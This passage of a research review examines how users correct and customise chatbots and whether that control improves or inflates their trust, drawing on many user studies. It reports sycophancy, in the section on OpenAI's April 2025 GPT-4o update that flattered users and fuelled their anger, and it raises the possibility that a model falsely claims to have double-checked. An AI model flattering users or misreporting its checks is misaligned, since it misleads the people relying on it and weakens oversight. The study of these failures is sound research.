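The barrier of *informativeness* concerns how much each side says. A user who types "try again" gives the model almost no information. A model can also do too much. When one participant asked for a change to a program, the chatbot damaged other parts of the code, which then needed repair.

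Knowing how a model works would help with some of this. A user who knows that the model still reads its earlier mistaken replies may start again with a clearer request. A participant in Arzberger and colleagues' diary study restarted for this reason. Restarting can be the better correction, although Sharma and colleagues count it as a failure to give feedback.

Other barriers have more to do with effort. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one person said, and several found it quicker to fix the answer themselves. Another said they probably wouldn't even try a certain kind of task again after learning that it took seven prompts. Learning something about how the model behaved led that person to give less feedback.

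The clearest gap in knowledge was that most of the five inexperienced users had not realised they could give the chatbot feedback. They needed only a functional mental model, which includes knowing that users can tell the chatbot what is wrong. The interviews did not measure how well anyone understood the models, so they cannot show whether people who understood more gave better feedback. Sharma and colleagues later built an interface, FeedbackGPT, to lower the barriers to giving feedback.

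### How often people correct a chatbot

Estimates of how many conversations contain user feedback vary widely because researchers count different things. Sharma and colleagues cite 38,992 conversations with feedback among about 1.02 million conversations with ChatGPT, which is 3.8%, although they print 3.89%. They credit the count to *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reports a higher share, about 12.8%, among 148,715 conversations in which the user sent more than one message. The higher figure is the fairer measure, because a user can comment on an answer only by sending a second message.

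The 12.8% is approximate. It adds 5,447 conversations in which GPT-4 detected user satisfaction to 13,582 in which it detected dissatisfaction, so it double-counts any conversation with both. But automated counts can also miss a lot of feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, found only 36% of this feedback.

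Liu and colleagues also used a broad definition, which counted users who rephrased a request or asked for a missing detail, as well as those who said the answer was wrong. The two sets of figures are compatible if people in long conversations often react to answers but rarely explain what was wrong with them. Sharma and colleagues quote examples from the ChatGPT conversations, including "wrong" and "The flow is not natural".

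### The theories behind custom instructions

Custom instructions give some idea of how the people who write them think a model works. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, collected 128 custom instructions from comments on four Reddit forums. About 92% were meant to address at least one of ten problems that the researchers had listed in advance, such as flattery, excessive hedging and unreliable citations. The researchers also found three common folk theories, or informal beliefs about why a model behaves as it does.

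The most common theory was that a chatbot has bad habits that users must switch off. One person banned any wording that might sound like an apology or regret. Another, who was not American, banned Fahrenheit, miles and pounds. This theory is roughly right, since OpenAI's ranking of instructions lets users override the default tone and style.

Other people told the chatbot to act as an expert, for example the "most qualified expert in the given subject". Findings on this technique are mixed. Neumann and colleagues reviewed work on system prompts and other standing instructions, and found many studies that successfully used such roles to set a model's goals and manner. Other studies found that roles barely affected the content of answers, and one concluded that their effect "might largely be random".

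In the remaining theory, the model is a machine with adjustable settings. One user defined three numbered levels of detail, from brief replies to in-depth discussion. That can work, because the instruction also describes each level in words. Another user wrote "temperature: 0.2" among the instructions for coding. Temperature is a real setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word, but it is set in the software that runs the model. Writing it in a custom instruction only adds those words to the model's input. The model may then write more cautiously, which would make the theory look correct.

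Clark and colleagues did not test whether any of these instructions worked, and people who discuss custom instructions on Reddit are probably keener than most users. Those users could not easily test the instructions either, because neither ChatGPT nor Claude had a way to confirm that it had applied a preference when the researchers examined them. Clark and colleagues describe the result as folklore, in which people copy prompts from sources they trust without measuring what the prompts do.

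Better theories would not remove all the uncertainty. Neumann and colleagues found studies in which models followed some rules more reliably than others, and lost track of instructions when the text was long or contained contradictions. Adding rules or changing their order could make a model's behaviour less stable. Some models followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. According to one study in the review, users were "essentially operating blind", because they could not tell what effect an instruction would have by reading it.

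This is a problem for the view that understanding must come first. A user who knows about the layers of instructions knows where to put a rule and why another rule might outrank it, but still has to test whether the model follows it. The same review describes automatically optimised prompts, some of which looked nothing like what a human expert would write. Knowing how a model works may therefore be a poor guide to the best wording.

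### The dispute over whether corrections help

If people diagnose errors badly, their corrections might do little good. Liu and colleagues found some support for this. They took real conversations in which users had complained about an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements. They gave it the original answer and the complaint for one, and only the original request for the other. They then used a separate scoring model to compare the replacements.

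The replacement that used the complaint won only 48% of the time, even when the scoring model was also given the complaint. When the scoring model was given only the original request, the replacement won 19% of the time. The lower figure is less surprising, because a complaint often reveals something that the request left out. For example, a shorter answer may score worse when the scoring model isn't told that the user asked for brevity.

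Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the replacements. Using the versions based on complaints, instead of those written from scratch, raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. In the worst case, the score fell from 52 to 32. They suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may become worse at following requests that are already clear.

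Shi and colleagues reported better results from training on feedback. On one test, this training raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9%. However, GPT-4 had written the improved answers used in training, so Phi 3 was also learning from a stronger model. Training Phi 3 on other GPT-4 answers, without user feedback, raised its score to 32.5%. For Qwen 2, another small model, training without user feedback did slightly better than training with it on the same measure.

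In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the problem lay in how researchers judge the answers. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

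They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better revision in cases where only the one based on the complaint had solved the problem. It chose the successful revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, often preferring improvements in style. Liu and colleagues also used automated judges, which may have missed corrections in the same way.

The results on real complaints are less reliable than they look, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided whether each problem had been solved. When the researchers checked 63 of these decisions by hand, agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the "missed" improvements may therefore not have been improvements. The test also measured whether a revision did what the user had asked, so a revision that followed a mistaken complaint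 could count as solving the problem.

A second experiment avoided most of these difficulties. The researchers took good answers and planted errors in them. In one, for example, they changed a command to delete inactive users from a database into a command that deleted every user. They knew what was wrong with each answer, and agreement between the automated scoring and the human check was much better, with a kappa of 0.81. They also varied how much the simulated user told the model:

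| What the user tells the model | Gemini 3 Flash fixes the error | Qwen3-8B fixes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an error | 86% | 49% |
| That the answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong with it | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

This is the most direct evidence that the success of a correction depends on the user's diagnosis. It also suggests that the diagnosis matters less as models improve. Compared with saying only that the answer was wrong, explaining how to fix it raised the success rate by 21 percentage points for the smaller model but only 6 for the larger one. However, the simulated users were always right, unlike the students trying to fix GPT-3.5's programs, so the table does not show how much harm a confident but mistaken diagnosis would do.

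Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a correction improves the answer it concerns, and did not train any models. They also discarded about half of the real feedback because it expressed a personal preference or would not help other users who asked the same question. Such corrections can work well in a conversation and still be poor training material. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction helps that user, but a company that trained on it might teach the model to leave cheese out of everyone's pasta.

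### When ratings make a model more flattering

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not explain what was right or wrong with an answer. A person may click thumbs-up because the answer is correct, kind, or in agreement with them, and the company receives the same click in each case. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused. These users knew what they wanted, so understanding the model better would not have made their praise a better guide for training.

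The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 shows what can happen when a company trains a model on users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during one stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

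Besides complimenting people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's usual checks did not catch this before the release. The automated tests gave good results, but none was designed to measure flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

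OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Users' ratings had counted in favour of the new model twice, in training and in the decision to release it. They may also have helped to expose the problem, since OpenAI was monitoring user feedback that weekend.

The episode does not show how much of the flattery came from ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalisation features to give users greater control over how ChatGPT behaves. Users can ask for blunter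 answers with such features, but those who haven't noticed the flattery have no reason to do so.

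## The view that user controls can create false confidence

OpenAI responded to the flattery problem partly by promising users more controls. Sceptics worry that someone who has chosen a chatbot's name, tone and rules may start to think of it as their own and trust it more, even if it is no more reliable than before. The company still decides how to train the model, what to put in the system prompt and when to change either.

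Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, cite an experiment in which people who had customised a chatbot felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. That could limit the learning that supporters of participation hope for, since people may learn little from mistakes they excuse.

People can also have good reason to trust a chatbot more after customising it. Good instructions can make its answers more useful, and some people trust chatbots too little to begin with. To show that the extra confidence is false, researchers have to measure reliability as well as trust, which is much easier with numerical forecasts than with conversations.

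### Forecasts that people can adjust

People often abandon a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if they do worse without it. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts.

In one experiment, 288 people read nine facts about each of 20 American high-school students and were asked to predict the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. (A student at the 80th percentile scored higher than about 80% of the others.) Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew to be off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for accurate predictions. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model, but 76% did when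 they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment had little effect on how many chose the model. The share was 47% when they couldn't change its predictions, 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. A change of 2 percentiles can't do much about an average error of 17.5, and people moved the predictions by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People seem to want some control but not to care much about the amount, which is what sceptics fear about chatbot settings.

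In a third experiment, some people adjusted the model's predictions in the first round, while others had to accept them. Those who made adjustments later had more confidence in the model, relative to their confidence in themselves, than the others did. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments, against 12% of the others. However, the people who had to accept the model's predictions had made none of their own, so they hadn't seen how far off their own might be.

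The extra trust was justified in this case. People who relied on their own judgement in the second round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who made limited adjustments to the model's predictions were off by 17.9. Giving people a little control led them to use something better than their unaided judgement, so it reduced under-reliance.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from the same task. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, received a recommended prediction for each high-school student, either from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to submit the recommendation as it stood, and others could change it freely. Being able to change the recommendations made people more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, against 41) but slightly less accurate, with an average error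 of 18.0 percentiles, against 17.4 for those who couldn't change them.

Participants were also slightly less likely to change a recommendation when it was badly wrong. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones. This is not very surprising, because they had only the same facts as the model and received no feedback during the task. Still, Sele and Chugunova found that the power to make changes raised confidence and slightly lowered accuracy.

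*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to earn people's trust in a model, letting them adjust its predictions and explaining how it works. The study asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, against 51.1% when they could not. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model took account of the weather and the time of day. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

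Being able to adjust the model did more than explanation to persuade people to use it. However, participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers didn't check how closely they had looked. As in the American experiments, people who could adjust the model also predicted better on average, mainly because more of them used it. Some adjustments seem to have improved on the model's predictions, since 67 of the 68 people who beat the model had access to them.

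Chatbot users know less about the effect of their changes than any of these forecasters. They can only guess what writing "be accurate" in their custom instructions will do, whereas someone who changes a forecast from 60 to 62 knows exactly what they have done.

### People who have customised a chatbot

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Skjuve and her colleagues surveyed people in Britain and the United States about why they customise chatbots and what they think they gain. The respondents had used features such as custom instructions, most of them with ChatGPT. The researchers analysed 169 sets of answers, after discarding 28 from people who appeared to have used AI to complete the survey.

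Most people had practical reasons for customising their chatbot. About 83% wanted more useful answers with less effort, 40% wanted emotional support or company, 24% wanted a chatbot they could trust, and 19% wanted one that would disagree with them more. Smaller numbers wanted it to be more playful, to seem more or less human, or to work like an extension of their own mind. About 70% had revised their first attempt at customising it.

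Many participants said that customising gave them a sense of control and ownership. One compared seeing the result to "watching your children succeed at hobbies and school". Another had made the chatbot less friendly, saying "I'd rather it be colder, so I feel a bit more in control".

Several users were also more confident in the chatbot's answers because they had set its tone, values, sources or limits. One said their version was over 90% accurate. Another had told the chatbot to double-check and triple-check its answers against credible sources. That instruction might make a model with a search tool look more things up, but it might also make the model write that it had checked when it hadn't.

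Skjuve and colleagues suggest that customisation can create *pseudo-autonomy*, in which users feel that they are shaping the AI while the provider still controls important parts of its behaviour. Users who ask for shorter answers usually get them, but the provider decides which choices to offer, and its instructions and safety rules take priority over the user's instructions.

The survey can't show how common this is, because the researchers did not examine the chatbots' behaviour. They don't know whether the customised versions were more accurate than the standard ones, and the participant who reported 90% accuracy may have been right. They found that people felt more in control and, in some cases, trusted the chatbot more. They say they are speculating when they suggest that this trust might be inflated.

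Skjuve and colleagues suggest one way user controls could create false confidence. Many participants had asked for a warmer chatbot, and the paper cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. If custom instructions have a similar effect, users could make a chatbot less reliable while trusting it more. But instructions don't change a model's weights as training does, so the effect may be weaker or absent. The participants who asked for more disagreement were trying to push the model in the opposite direction.

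A significant group of users still saw the chatbot as nothing more than a tool after customising it, so customising did not give everyone an inflated idea of what they had made. One wrote that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system". Another had told the chatbot to stop flattering them and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". That person learned from the attempt that the control had limits, which is the kind of learning that supporters of participation expect.

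### Control over the conversation

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, built a chatbot whose personality people could change during a conversation by moving eight sliders. The chatbot turned the slider positions into written instructions for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The 60 participants discussed a stressful deadline, a difficult team project and a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich. They valued the autonomy, found the chatbot more human-like and reported greater trust.

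The sliders covered traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. None of them controlled accuracy, so if the sliders raised trust, they did it by changing the chatbot's manner or just by being available. But everyone in the study had the sliders, so participants may have come to trust the chatbot because they enjoyed the conversations, and perhaps would have done so without any controls.

People can also feel in control of an ordinary chatbot, since they decide what to ask and when to stop. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries of these conversations for two weeks and then gave interviews. Their awareness of their own control over the conversations encouraged them to trust the chatbot, as did the familiarity that came from personalisation.

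A nuanced mental model of the AI also encouraged trust, so at least some of this trust was based on understanding. But the chatbots' personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine.

A sense of control might also affect what people blame when a conversation goes badly. Users who believe they control the model's behavior may assume they asked the wrong question and keep rewording it, when the problem is the model or an instruction they can't see.

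### A university's own chatbot

People may also trust a chatbot more because an institution they know has customised it. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot. The university had put its name and colours on the interface but had not trained a model. The default model was GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time, and the system prompt was "You're a helpful assistant."

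The main comparison concerns 116 people who used both chatbots at least once a month. They rated each one on scales from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| False or invented answers noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Concern about privacy | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about false answers | 4.18 | 4.13 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in caution. The difference in privacy concerns was at least partly justified, because the university kept people's chats out of model training and had them processed within the European Union.

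The belief that the university's chatbot made fewer things up is harder to justify. Hannig and colleagues gave both chatbots 50 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 of them and ChatGPT to 19. That gap could be chance, and the university's chatbot did slightly better on a much larger test of recognising invented answers (72% correct, against 70%). These tests don't establish that either chatbot was more truthful, but they give some reason to doubt that the university's was as superior as its users thought.

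The university's logo may have reassured people. The interface may also have made them less alert, since the university's warning about false information appeared only on the login page, while ChatGPT's appeared beneath the text box. But the survey can't show that either caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign people to a chatbot or vary one feature at a time. Participants used the university's chatbot mainly for work and study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes too. Only ChatGPT could search the web and accept files. Questions about the university's chatbot also always came first in the questionnaire.

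Hannig and colleagues ruled out some explanations. Participants could switch to other models in the university's chatbot, but the results were much the same among the 68 who never had. The researchers also found no clear evidence that frequency of use explained the difference in perceived errors. However, when they compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT, the difference in trust was no longer significant. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use the same chatbot with or without the logo would be a much better test of the logo's effect.

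The university had customised the chatbot, and its members could do little more than choose a model, so the study did not directly test whether people trust a chatbot more after setting it up themselves. It does suggest that people can perceive large differences in reliability between two products that run on the same model. Many participants knew little about what the university had changed. Only about a fifth of the 116 answered all five factual questions about its chatbot correctly, and 15% got none right.

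### Taking credit for hidden instructions

Neumann and colleagues analysed system prompts that companies had released or that people had collected online. These prompts can set a chatbot's personality, tell it which requests to refuse and build in particular values, such as political neutrality. They also surveyed 109 users, who cared especially about privacy and freedom from bias. The users wanted to see the prompts and have some influence over them, although the kind of control they considered meaningful depended on which part of the chatbot's behaviour it would affect.

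Users can blame the model for a restriction that the company wrote, as in the Mario and Luigi example. They can also wrongly credit their own settings with something the company did. Skjuve and colleagues point out that users may find it hard to tell the behaviour they configured from behaviour that was already there.

Suppose someone adds "tell me when you are unsure" to their custom instructions, and the chatbot starts each doubtful answer with a caveat. If the system prompt already contained a similar line, the user will overestimate how well custom instructions work and have no reason to doubt this until the company removes its own line. The caveats may then become rarer, and the user won't know why, since their instruction is still in place. Removing that instruction earlier might have exposed the mistake, but few people are likely to do that while a setting seems to be working.

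Neumann and colleagues did not measure how often users make either mistake, and they say researchers still lack evidence on how system prompts shape what users think and expect. Publishing the prompts would help users see when they and the company had asked for the same thing, but not how much difference each line makes. Companies rarely report systematic tests of that.

### Whether control makes people less careful

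The false confidence that sceptics fear would do most harm if it made people stop checking answers. *Shorter and Simpler* (2025) reports an experiment that suggests otherwise, in which 194 people used Google's chatbot Gemini to look into four health topics. Some couldn't customise the responses, some could if they wished, and some had to. The options were changes such as making a response shorter or longer.

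Customising made people feel more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied with the responses and rated the source as more credible. A sceptic would predict this, since cutting an answer to half its length doesn't make it more accurate. But the sense of control also strengthened people's intentions to check the facts, which the researchers describe as an empowering effect. Perhaps people who have helped shape an answer feel more responsible for what they do with it.

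The result is encouraging, but people who intend to check a fact may not do it, especially if they are in a hurry. The link between control and credibility is also only a correlation. People who already thought well of Gemini may have been more inclined to feel in control of it.

Hannig and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT reported being just as careful with it, so more trust may not always mean less caution. That finding relies on self-reports, and the scale that measured caution was not very reliable. Sele and Chugunova instead recorded what people did. Those who could change the recommendations altered 63% of them, but their predictions were slightly worse than if they had left every recommendation alone.

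## Does taking part make people judge a model more accurately?

If people learn by doing, those who configure or correct a model should come to judge it more accurately than people who only use it. If people need to understand a model before they can steer it, practice should mainly help those who already know something about the model or the subject. If the controls mostly create false confidence, people who use them should think more highly of the model but get no better at telling when it is wrong.

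Most experiments on this question measure either people's estimates of a model's overall accuracy or their ability to find its errors, and results for one may not hold for the other.

### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 online workers to review a simulated program for finding human faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn the boxes that marked the faces by hand so that they could control when mistakes occurred. Each worker saw three rounds of 30 photos. In 18 of the 90 photos, a face had no box or something other than a face had one.

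Some participants only said whether each result was right or wrong. Others also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause made this more believable, but the corrections had no effect on the program. Some people in each group saw the program improve from 70% accuracy in the first round to 90% in the third, some saw it decline from 90% to 70%, and the rest saw it stay at 80%.

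After each round, people estimated how accurate the program had been. Those who corrected its mistakes gave lower estimates and, at the end, trusted the program less. Both effects were small, with correcting accounting for roughly 3.5% of the variation in estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust (generalised eta squared of 0.035 and 0.049). Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust the program more if it improved after they corrected it, but correcting lowered trust whether or not the program improved. They suspect that people remembered the mistakes better because fixing one takes longer than agreeing with a correct result.

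This result fits neither the hope that people learn by correcting a system nor the fear that correcting it makes them trust it too much. Participants could still generally tell whether the program was getting better or worse, and those who made corrections could tell about as well as the others.

One finding does support the sceptics. Among people who corrected the program, those who saw it improve were more likely than those who saw no change to believe it had used their feedback correctly. They credited their corrections with an improvement that the researchers had planned in advance.

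People who fixed the boxes also believed the program was learning from them, so either the work or the belief could have lowered their trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these effects in a study of 107 people, all of whom saw a program that was right 80% of the time in every round. Some fixed the boxes and some only marked results right or wrong. In each group, the researchers told some people that the program was learning from them and others that their answers would go to researchers for quality control.

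Believing that the program was learning made no detectable difference. People who fixed the boxes were more inclined to think that the program had got worse (generalised eta squared 0.037), but the difference in their estimates of its accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, and there was no significant difference in trust. According to the paper's abstract, correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which the 2020 results support better than the new ones. The new experiment also reuses the earlier one's data for two of its four groups. Average estimates of accuracy fell between the first round and the last, although the program's accuracy never changed.

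### Correcting a program that sorts text

The 2026 paper also reports two experiments with text, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 computing students. Participants reviewed a simple but real program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its decision. They reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the program was right 80% of the time in each round. The researchers had taught it to associate "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" with history so that participants would have flaws to find.

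One group gave the program no feedback. A second corrected the topic and rated the relevance of the five words. A third did both and also replaced the program's words with better ones. The researchers told the second and third groups that the program would learn from their feedback, which again was untrue.

This time, giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy in either experiment. People in every group, including those who gave no feedback, thought the program was getting better when it wasn't, so giving feedback can't explain the perceived improvement. The effect of this perceived improvement was substantial among the online workers (generalised eta squared 0.166) and smaller among the students (0.045). For the students, the researchers varied the order of the passages in case the later ones happened to look easier. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that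 participants gradually became more accepting of the program's reasoning.

They think the two kinds of task differ because a face is either in the photo or not, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most. Correcting the face detector feels like fixing a machine's mistakes, while choosing words feels more like teaching the program your own judgment. But the researchers did not compare more and less subjective versions of the same task, and the text program also showed reasons for its decisions, which the face detector did not. People who corrected only the topic were fixing plain errors too, yet they rated the program no lower than people who gave no feedback. Perhaps the difference is that redrawing boxes is more tedious than changing a label.

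Chatbot users correct both facts and matters of taste. Repeatedly fixing invented dates might make someone too wary of a chatbot, while adjusting its tone might not. However, neither program was a language model, and participants had to review every result in a session that lasted 11 to 24 minutes on average, whereas chatbot users choose when to comment and often don't. The mistakes were also easy to see, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed to recognise enough of them. Participants estimated how often the programs were right, but weren't asked to predict which photo or passage would cause the next mistake.

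In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019), people who could correct a recommendation system's reasoning reported understanding it better, while repeated use without corrections made no significant difference. But people can feel they understand a system better without getting better at predicting it, as some users of Kulesza and colleagues' internet radio service did.

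### Learning where a translator goes wrong

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people could find a system's errors and whether they improved with practice. Forty-five people with varying knowledge of French each worked through 16 short passages of spoken French, which the speech-recognition model Whisper had translated into English sentence by sentence. A language model then answered a multiple-choice question using only the translation. In 11 of the passages, a translation error made it answer wrongly.

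Before the language model answered, participants could send any of the sentences to a "professional" for a correct translation. They had to decide which sentences Whisper was likely to have translated too badly for the language model to answer the question, and could ignore minor awkwardness.

The scoring discouraged people from sending everything. If the language model answered correctly, the player received

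points = 12 × (1 − sentences sent / sentences in the passage)

and if it answered wrongly because the player had missed the harmful error, the player lost 6 points. Han and colleagues then calculated *simple regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the score the player got. For a passage of four sentences with one harmful error, the results would be:

| Sentences the player sends | Points | Regret |
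|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty one | 9 | 0 |
| The faulty one and one other | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 |
| None, or only sound ones | −6 | 15 |

If all four sentences were good enough, the best choice would be to send none and collect 12 points. Regret therefore penalises both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Across all participants, scores rose and regret fell over the 16 passages, so people got better at choosing which sentences to send. The 18 people with intermediate French improved fastest, and the 14 fluent speakers, who started out better, also improved. The 13 with only basic French did not improve, and their regret tended to rise as they sent more sentences to avoid losing points.

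This fits the view that people need some knowledge before they can learn from practice, although these participants needed to know French, not how Whisper works. They had the most trouble using the topic as a clue, even though Whisper tended to do worse on sport than on science. They improved most on sentences that were incomplete or unnatural, and on those where noise or similar-sounding words had led to errors. The results may therefore apply less to chatbots, whose mistakes often come in complete and natural sentences.

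One group of participants also saw Whisper's transcription of the French, and another saw highlights marking likely errors in the English. With the highlights, the language model answered 70% of the questions correctly, against about 65% with no extra help. But players' average total score fell from 46.9 to 38.5 because they sent so many highlighted sentences. The transcription raised the average score slightly, to 49.8. It seemed to help intermediate speakers a lot and hurt fluent speakers, perhaps because the fluent speakers listened less carefully, but each of those groups had only five or six people.

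The study also had no group that only watched, so it cannot show that people learned by choosing sentences rather than by seeing more translations. People may have improved partly by learning how the game worked, for instance that most passages contained a harmful error. Han and colleagues also adjusted the language groups by how closely people's ratings of other translations matched an automatic scorer's, moving people up a group if the match was close and down if it was poor. The "fluent" group may therefore have done well partly because it included people who were already good at spotting bad translations.

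### Learning without the right answers

Players in the translation game could gain or lose points on every passage, but people using a chatbot often never find out whether an answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what difference finding out makes when people talk to a language model repeatedly. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

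In their largest experiment, with 420 students, GPT-4.5 was right on the first four questions in one version and wrong on all four in the other. In both versions, it then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and confidently. (Half the students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the results here leave them out.) When the researchers had revealed the right answer after each discussion, students distinguished sharply between the two versions. The model that had been right persuaded 67% of them to change their answer, and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. When the researchers had not revealed the answers, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

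An earlier experiment in the paper suggests that people may notice a model's errors without acting on them. The 128 students who took part were not told the correct answers. They thought the model that had always been wrong made more mistakes than the one that had always been right, but on the last question they followed each model's advice about equally often (89% for the first and 90% for the second).

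Unlike ordinary chatbots, GPT-4.5 was told to persuade people, and the experiments did not compare students who corrected it with students who didn't. But the results point to a problem with learning from corrections, which is that people can correct only the mistakes they notice. A historian who fixes every wrong date in a chatbot's essays will learn how reliable its dates are, but may learn nothing about its errors in statistics. Someone could correct a model for months and become more confident about it in subjects where they can't spot its mistakes.

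### How people check Claude's answers

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) describes what people do outside experiments. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each from one week in January 2026. It used a Claude model to look for 11 behaviours that it considers signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal clearly, giving examples and checking facts.

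In about 86% of the conversations, users built on and refined Claude's answers instead of accepting the first reply. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of these conversations, compared with 3.2% of the others, and pointed out that Claude might lack relevant context in 22.8%, compared with 5.7%.

This may not mean that people become more critical as they work with a model. A user who replies "that doesn't follow, try again" is both questioning the reasoning and refining the answer. Longer conversations also give people more chances to do everything on the list, and careful people, or people with difficult tasks, may do more of both.

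The pattern changed when users had Claude produce something such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool, as they did in 12.3% of the conversations:

| Behaviour | Claude produced something | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Refining the answer | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Stating the goal clearly | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Specifying the format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Pointing out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
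| Questioning the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checking facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users gave more direction and refined the work more in these conversations, but they questioned the reasoning less, and fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common. Going back and forth with a model therefore doesn't always mean being critical of it. One possible explanation is that people relax once they have shaped something themselves. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking, but it also gives less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in designing a web page than in a legal analysis, and people may test code by running it, which would not appear in the conversation.

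In only 30% of conversations did users tell Claude how to interact with them, such as by asking it to challenge their assumptions. Anthropic recommends giving such instructions more often, but its data don't show whether people who do so judge Claude's answers any better.

These figures are correlations, and they come from a company with an interest in people using its product. Anthropic also warns that its sample probably over-represents early adopters. More importantly, the index counts how often users question answers without measuring whether they were right to do so. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) has the same limitation. It finds that people who have used Claude for longer are more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor responses may have stopped using Claude, but neither explanation would show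 that users can tell when Claude is wrong.

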